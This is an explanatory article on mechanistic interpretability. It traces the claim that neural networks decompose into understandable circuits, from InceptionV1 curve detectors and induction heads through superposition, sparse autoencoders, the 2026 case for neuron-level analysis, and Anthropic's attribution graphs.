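# Chris Olah's and Anthropic's case that neural networks decompose into circuits

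## What is the claim, and what was the first evidence for it?

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its basic units are neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are good. This produces millions or billions of numbers with no documentation.

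Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to read those numbers and work out what computation they carry out. Chris Olah, who worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, is one of its founding figures. The programme's first general statement dates from the OpenAI period, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about trained networks:

- Features are the fundamental unit of a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case, and most of the essay's examples are single neurons.
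- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand just as they can study features.
- Analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues presented these under the heading "Three Speculative Claims" and compared them to three theses about cells that Theodor Schwann put forward in 1839. Two of Schwann's theses survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong. Even the first of the essay's claims was contentious in 2020, because many researchers believed that image networks respond mainly to texture and that apparent detectors of ears or cars were misreadings.

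### What the claim commits one to

A circuit here is a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights between them. If two features in adjacent layers are the directions n₁ and n₂, and W is the matrix of weights between the layers, then the connection between the features has strength n₁Wn₂ᵀ. Circuits can overlap. A curve detector belongs to the circuit that builds it and also to every later circuit that builds circle or spiral detectors from it. The claim that networks decompose into circuits therefore doesn't require them to divide into separate modules.

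The definition is also very permissive. All of a network's neurons and weights together count as a circuit, so every network trivially consists of circuits. The claim is substantive only if the circuits have to be understandable. The weak version is that some behaviours of some networks run through circuits that a person can understand. The strong version is that the whole network consists of such circuits, with nothing important left over. One good example is enough to establish the weak version, but even many good examples give much less support to the strong one, because researchers tend to write up the circuits that turned out to be understandable.

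Olah and colleagues leaned towards the strong reading. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. They could show this in detail for only a handful of cases.

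### The curve detectors

The cases came from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to try to study them one at a time. That was the stated plan of the article series on the project in Distill, an online journal. The best-studied neurons are a family of about ten in the layer mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation, and the orientations together cover most of the circle. The researchers chose curves as a middle ground between edge detectors, which everyone accepted that networks learn, and ear detectors, which many doubted they learn.

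These neurons get most of their input from line detectors and from cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the image, so the connection from one early curve neuron to one later curve neuron is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Draw the grid for two neurons with the same preferred orientation and a curve appears in it: strong positive weights along an arc, small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron, in other words, adds up evidence that a short piece of curve lies along the tangent at each point of the arc. For an early neuron with the opposite orientation the weights along the arc are negative, so its firing counts as evidence against. If the two orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that fits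 better. And the whole arrangement rotates as one moves from one member of the family to the next. (The grids are a slight simplification. Each is the product of two successive sets of weights, and multiplying them out ignores a ReLU in between.)

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

1. Start from noise, adjust the image to raise the neuron's activation, and the result is a curve. Everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more.
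2. The ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation.
3. Drawn curves excite it too, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
4. Rotate an image that excites one neuron and that neuron gradually falls silent as the next one in the family starts up.
5. The weights coming in spell out a method for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that draw on it respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
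7. A person who understands the method can set all the weights by hand and get curve detectors that behave much like the originals.

A neuroscientist who records from neurons with electrodes would recognise the earlier items on this list. The last three require access to the weights, which is the main advantage of studying an artificial network rather than a brain.

The follow-up paper *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) measured some of this for one neuron. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His labels matched the activations well, and images that activated the neuron strongly nearly always contained a suitable curve. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and when the team weighted images by how much they contribute to its average activation, clear and imperfect curves made up 55%.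 The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron, and a closer look did reveal faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had marked as having none. That explanation is reasonable, though 55% is a good deal lower than the pictures suggest. The neuron is also fragile, in that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move its activation by several standard deviations.

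The hand-set weights are the most persuasive item on the list, since a wrong account of how a detector works will not usually yield a working detector. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a network with hand-set weights and found that its neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations of drawn curves. The method they had read off the weights is therefore sufficient for that behaviour, but it may not be all that the original weights do. Olah and colleagues said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they did not rule out that something other than a curve occasionally activates the neurons. They argued only that any such stimulus must be rare or weak in its effect.

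*Curve Detectors* reported gaps in the range of orientations that the curve-detecting neurons cover, and attributed them partly to other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later filled in gaps with curve features that inspecting single neurons had not revealed. It found them using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features.

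Studying a whole network this way could also take too long. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They argued that a family's basic function is usually clear at a glance and that only the full investigation is slow.

### Dog heads

A circuit spanning four layers gave some evidence that the approach works for more abstract features. ImageNet includes over a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for recognising them. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them, and then feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The spatial weights also make sense, since a neuron for a head joined to a neck is excited by a head only on the side where the head should be. The network could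 have used a cruder method, such as detecting any jumble of fur, eyes and snout, and the team was surprised that training produced this circuit instead.

The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for curves. Some connections reach the final head detectors without passing through the left and right pathways. The most important test, editing the weights and checking that the predicted change follows, was still planned for a future article. The essay's remaining example, in which a car feature spreads over neurons that mostly detect dogs, suggested that single neurons might not be the right unit of analysis.

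### Do the same circuits form everywhere?

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and one other family of low-level detectors in several image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. They explained that this fell short because two neurons in different networks can have highly correlated activations and still detect different things, such as a fur texture and a dog's body. A proper test would involve characterising the features in each network and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

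The other family was the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth, coarse pattern on the other. They probably help find the edges of objects in front of blurred backgrounds. Nobody on the team had expected them, which makes them a better test than curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) partly made the proper comparison. In InceptionV1, the strongest inputs to these neurons fall into two groups, one that responds to high frequencies in general and one that responds to low frequencies, and each detector places the two groups on opposite sides. Olah's team found the same detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In the other networks whose weights they analysed, they found the same two groups of inputs in the same kind of arrangement. This is evidence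 for a universal circuit as well as a universal feature, but only for one circuit, early in image networks.

*Zoom In* had also named a result that would count as "extremely strong evidence": an artificial network predicting a feature unknown to biologists that they then found in a brain. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate, and something very like them has since been found in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at natural images, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to generate images that should excite a given neuron, and showed those images to the same mice. The images drove neurons to about 75% of the response produced by their single best image, compared with a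 predicted 85%. Many neurons had a field of view in two parts, one responding to a texture wherever it was shifted and the other to one fixed pattern. In about three quarters of the neurons sampled, the texture part preferred higher spatial frequencies. Andreas Tolias, a co-author, said in a University of Göttingen release that an animal needs such signals to separate an object from its background, which is close to the role that Olah's team had proposed for the detectors in InceptionV1.

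The match is good but not exact. In InceptionV1, both halves of the detector respond to a frequency range in general, whereas the coarse half of the mouse neuron responds to a particular pattern. The study also doesn't show that mouse neurons build the feature from the same two components, so it supports universal features more than universal circuits. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a preprint version of the study, drew the connection to artificial networks in its abstract and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both; the abstract of the journal version leaves that sentence out. The prediction could have failed, and it mostly came true. Universality now has much better support than it had in 2020, though the claim is still limited to early vision.

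### From images to text

Studying language models required different tools. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues took up this problem at Anthropic in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a project led by Olah. A transformer, the standard kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. Some are attention layers, whose attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the rest are MLP layers, which contain the neurons. Elhage and colleagues greatly simplified the problem by studying models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers.

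Their main step was to split each head into two independent parts. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at token i. The head's output there is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ).

Aᵢⱼ is how much token i attends to token j, and the softmax makes these numbers positive and sum to one for each i. The product W_QᵀW_K, called the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to. The product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from those tokens and how that changes the prediction. With the attention numbers held fixed, the rest of the model is linear, so one can multiply the matrices to get a table of which tokens raise the probability of which others.

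In a one-layer model these tables are enormous (a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 2.5 billion entries per head) but readable, and they explain some of the model's errors. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because separate tables independently determine where the head looks and what it predicts.

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first, and the circuit the paper is best known for appears. Suppose the text runs "A B … A" and the model has to predict what comes next.

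1. At the token B, a head in the first layer attends to the token just before and adds a record of it to B's residual stream. The vector at B now carries the information that A came before.
2. At the second A, a head in the second layer searches for a position whose preceding token was A. Its QK circuit matches the current token against the records that the first head left, so the best match is B.
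3. The OV circuit of the second head copies B, which raises the probability that B comes next.

The second-layer head, called an induction head, lets a model continue a pattern that it has seen only once, earlier in the same text. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a random string of tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words usually follow which are no help. The heads still attended to the right places. Their matrices also had mostly positive eigenvalues, a mathematical sign of matching and copying that the team treated as strong evidence but not proof. In Olah's simpler restatement in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the first head turns a feature X into "the previous token was X", and the induction head turns X into "say X".

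According to a later correction, a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the basic mechanism was still correct.

Induction heads occur in large models as well as toy models. But the method did not work on the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their neurons apply a nonlinear function, so one cannot multiply through them as one can through attention with the pattern held fixed. Elhage and colleagues also tried to identify what each neuron detects, an approach that had worked on InceptionV1, but mostly failed. They had trouble even forming hypotheses, except about some neurons roughly 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a follow-up note of February 2023, Olah still called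 this the paper's biggest weakness. The suspected cause was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

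## Are the basic units single neurons or learned features?

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, had already caused trouble in the work on images. Olah and colleagues described one in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They ruled out some subtle property that cats and cars share, because images optimised to excite the neuron contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such neurons make the weights around them hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight represents 25 possible connections, and researchers can't tell from the weight alone which of them matter.

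Their explanation, superposition, came from a single circuit. The layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, this neuron's output seemed to spread over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than feed a dedicated car detector. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else, Olah and colleagues ruled out difficulty in telling cars from dogs as the cause of the mixing. They suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can recover which of the two is present from the overall pattern. A layer has room for many features mixed in this way because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

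### When sharing pays

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show the effect beyond doubt. Its input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W squeezes them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the network then tries to recover the original list:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and the bias b to reduce the squared difference between x' and x, with more important features counting for more.

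The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. The hidden layer then holds one number, the first feature's value minus the second's.

- The input (0.8, 0) becomes 0.8. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU removes the negative value, so the output is (0.8, 0), exactly right.
- The input (0.8, 0.5) becomes 0.3, and the output is (0.3, 0). The first feature comes back far too weak and the second has vanished.

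Without the ReLU, the network would reconstruct even the first input incorrectly, as (0.8, −0.8). A linear network gains nothing from this kind of sharing.

Whether it is better for two features to share one dimension depends on how often both are active at once. Suppose that each is active with probability p, independently of the other, that its value when active is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that both matter equally. Sharing causes errors only when both are active, which happens with probability p², and the average squared error is p²/3. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always guessing the average value for the other produces an error of p/3 − p²/4. If both features are always active, sharing produces four times as much error (1/3 against 1/12). At p = 0.1 its error is about nine times smaller, and at p = 0.01 about a hundred times smaller. Superposition therefore works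 well when features are sparse, meaning usually absent.

The trained networks behaved this way. A network with five dimensions, trained on 20 features that were always active, kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them, at first in opposed pairs like the one above and then in more complicated geometric arrangements. Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to compute absolute values on features in superposition, which shows that networks can compute with such features as well as store them.

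This shows that superposition can happen, but the team chose how sparse and important the features were, and called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* offers more direct evidence from a search for over 100 known features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features through overlapping combinations of a few neurons, as the hypothesis predicts. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to more abstract properties of the context.

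*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recommends distinguishing polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one possible cause. Polysemanticity could also occur if features were perfectly perpendicular to one another but did not line up with the neurons.

### Recovering the features

Anthropic's researchers first hoped to train language models without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

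They explained this with a calculation of loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In their example, a neuron is either on or off, and four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time, but otherwise has to split the probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits the probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. So training favours a neuron that responds to two features, even where superposition is impossible.

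The team turned to recovering features from an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder converts a layer's activations x into feature activations fᵢ, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)ᵢ

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space, and there are usually many more directions than neurons. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣᵢfᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each x from only a few features. Without the second term, an autoencoder with more features than neurons could more or less copy its input without revealing anything about it.

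Bricken and colleagues tried this on roughly the simplest language model they didn't already understand, which had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and closely studied one with 4,096 features. A team member rated the interpretability of features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

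Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides. Percentages like this can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that a small rise in loss is much more serious for a good model than for a bad one. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single point in a language model usually left it no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

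In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features scored about as well on automated interpretability ratings as features from trained transformers, and the usual measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar. Some of the structure in these features probably comes from the text itself, because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, which an autoencoder can pick out. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature or uses it.

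The control does less to weaken evidence about what features do. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder without any information about how the activations affect the model's output, so those effects could serve as a separate test. A feature that fires on one kind of text should also make suitable next tokens more likely. A random network makes no sensible predictions for its features to influence, so it doesn't offer another explanation when a feature passes this test.

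### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. They accept that circuits exist, and the dispute is over whether a circuit's nodes should be the network's own neurons or features that a second network has learned. The definition in *Zoom In* allows both.

Learned features are an approximation that leaves part of the original computation unexplained, which is a good reason to prefer neurons if they work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. They ranked units by estimated influence, kept the top ones, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, so the neuron circuits were about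 as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

Neurons had looked much worse before partly because earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output, which mixes many neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. But the comparison was based on the number of units needed for a simple grammatical task, and a circuit of 200 neurons could be small and still make no sense to anyone.

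Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the more radical argument. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he wrote that he and Olah had misread the car circuit. If the network had stored a car feature among the dog neurons, some later neuron should have weights that pick out that particular combination and recover the car, but Cammarata says none does. He added that this was the only such circuit he had ever seen and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another. His argument removes the founding example, but not the later evidence from language models.

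He has also changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now explains it by a V shape that cats and cars share. He and his co-authors had ruled out this kind of shared property in 2020, and a V shape doesn't obviously explain why the neuron also responds to cat legs.

The retrained versions of InceptionV1 are better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and the training data the same, made architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, and found that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were now easy to interpret. He then varied the network's size 300-fold. If lack of space causes superposition, neurons in the smallest networks should respond to unrelated things. Instead, the smallest networks had broader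 neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger networks had separate neurons for more specific kinds. This is a fair test, and the results are evidence against the hypothesis, at least for image classifiers. A language model has far more to represent than ImageNet's thousand labels, so it may have more need to use the same neuron for unrelated features.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, by contrast, presents evidence that neurons explain AlexNet less well than principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata blames old architectures for much of the mess.

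For language models, Cammarata reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warned that these shares depend on where one sets the threshold for "one thing". In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization, meaning that the neuron extended what it detects to something related, but someone else could say the neuron has two meanings.

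*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* notes that researchers variously ask whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description fits it, or whether it plays a single causal role, and that a unit can pass one test and fail another. The median score of 0 from 2023 and the 90% from 2026 come from different models, tools and criteria, so they can't be compared directly.

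### Testing the neurons

Goodfire's companion paper put firmer numbers on the claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many separate MLP blocks, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The team then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

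- A judge model given the description could tell text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, in the range where it fires strongly.
- Agents could write text that made neurons fire harder than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most impressive because it ties the description to the neuron's role in the model. Distinguishing a passage about Colorado from random text is much easier than distinguishing it from a passage about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also conceded that some neurons are polysemantic, and argued only that a neuron's important firings serve a few functions.

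Another way to interpret a neuron is to look at what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellows programme. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel, so it looks polysemantic if judged only by the prompts that activate it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent related concepts.

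This partly explains how both camps could be right about what they saw. Bricken and colleagues' rater had looked mainly at when a neuron fires, and a neuron that fires on scattered inputs can still have one recognisable effect. But its effect can also vary with context, and the 1% counts only cases where a neuron adds unrelated concepts at the same moment.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the job, but they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

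Two fellows don't speak for Anthropic's interpretability researchers. As recently as August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay, those researchers described neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026).

Outside researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay than its many admirers online. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which also draws on MIT Technology Review, reports three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected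 that the essay gives the public too optimistic a view of the field.

These reactions came before the November papers, which make "hunch" a less fair description. Hilton's objection still applies. A good label for every neuron would still fall far short of explaining how the neurons jointly produce an answer, and many neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Within each family of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the absolute number kept rising. In Google's Gemma 3 family it rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's own figure, that its rule keeps 7.8% of the active neurons, also left out a block of neurons that is active for every token. Including that block raises the share to about 18%.

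Linda Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects a well-trained model at or near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in its neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream, because every layer has to communicate through it. If she is right, neurons are reasonable nodes for a circuit, but the connections between them still run through the compressed residual stream. Turner and colleagues describe the same problem for learned features, since even a perfect set of them would have to read from and write to a space too small to keep them apart.

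## How does Anthropic trace circuits in a language model, and what has it found?

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know which features affect which others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for finding this out. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the model's next token. The team used it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

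### Building the graph

Circuits are hard to trace with sparse autoencoders because the next MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of all their features, which makes it hard to tell how much any one feature contributed. Ameisen and colleagues instead used a transcoder, a second network that takes in an MLP layer's input and uses sparse features to predict that layer's output.

Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

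a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the error in ŷ, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these Copenhagen features into features in the first layer.

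The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active, and its error was 21.7%.

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The team included only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate the figure. Even so, the two models disagree half the time, and in those cases the replacement can't be used to explain the original's answer.

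The team therefore repairs the replacement model for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as fixed corrections, called error nodes, and they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values the original model computed. The repaired model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the corrections force it to, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. The reason for freezing is that it makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. (The price is that the graph can't explain why the model attended where it did.) The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

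A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the sum of the weights along every path from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A source with activation 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the target. The sum of all the edges into a feature is its value before the threshold is applied.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The team takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node to sum to one. Call the resulting matrix A. Its powers measure influence along longer and longer paths, and the total over all paths is

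A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. Hundreds may still remain, so they group features with similar roles by hand. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's initial D mattered.

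The final step is to test these findings about the replacement model on the original model. Researchers usually push a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation and measure the effect on later features and the answer. If the graph contains an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A is almost guaranteed to weaken B because of how the edge was calculated. The informative results are the indirect effects, such as how the change in B affects feature C, and the model's final output. The tests also favor the graph in some ways, since the team typically tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect, and often needed unnaturally strong changes.

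In a more systematic check on 20 prompts, the team switched off every feature in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between its predicted influence in the graph and its actual effect on later features. Predictions were reasonably good a layer or so after a change but much worse many layers later.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could do the same, or it could have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

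The graph contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, and the word "capital" excites "say a capital" features. Both the Texas and "say a capital" features then excite "say Austin" features, which make "Austin" more likely. The other route consists of direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

The team then suppressed each group in Haiku itself:

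- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Haiku named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the "say a capital" features led to completions that weren't capitals at all.

In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer. The later part of the circuit evidently finds the capital of whichever state the features represent. Some other swaps, where the new features didn't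 represent a US state, needed a stronger intervention.

The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much came through the shortcut. The transcoder itself may exaggerate the shortcut. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small Boolean network whose workings were known in advance, a cross-layer transcoder could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output. The training penalty favours skipping steps because it adds little when early features write to every later layer. This bias is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of direct paths from Dallas to Austin, but not of the path through Texas, because it removes intermediate steps rather than adding them.

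### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Because Haiku writes one token at a time, it could have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word, which is what the researchers had expected.

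When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they did this at the line break, not at other positions. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, since the "rabbit" features helped produce the "like" that sets up the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

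Evidence of planning in open models is mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts something as planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and shapes the words before it. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-3, features for "accountant" made the model write "an" rather than "a", which meets the definition over a very short distance. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning even in the smallest models it tested, whereas *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found none when Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote a rhyming poem.

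Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the Haiku experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Steering worked only at or next to the last token before the rhyme, and never at the line break. Jacopin also ran a test that didn't use the transcoders or the chosen features, either of which might have explained this result. The test replaced the whole residual stream at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

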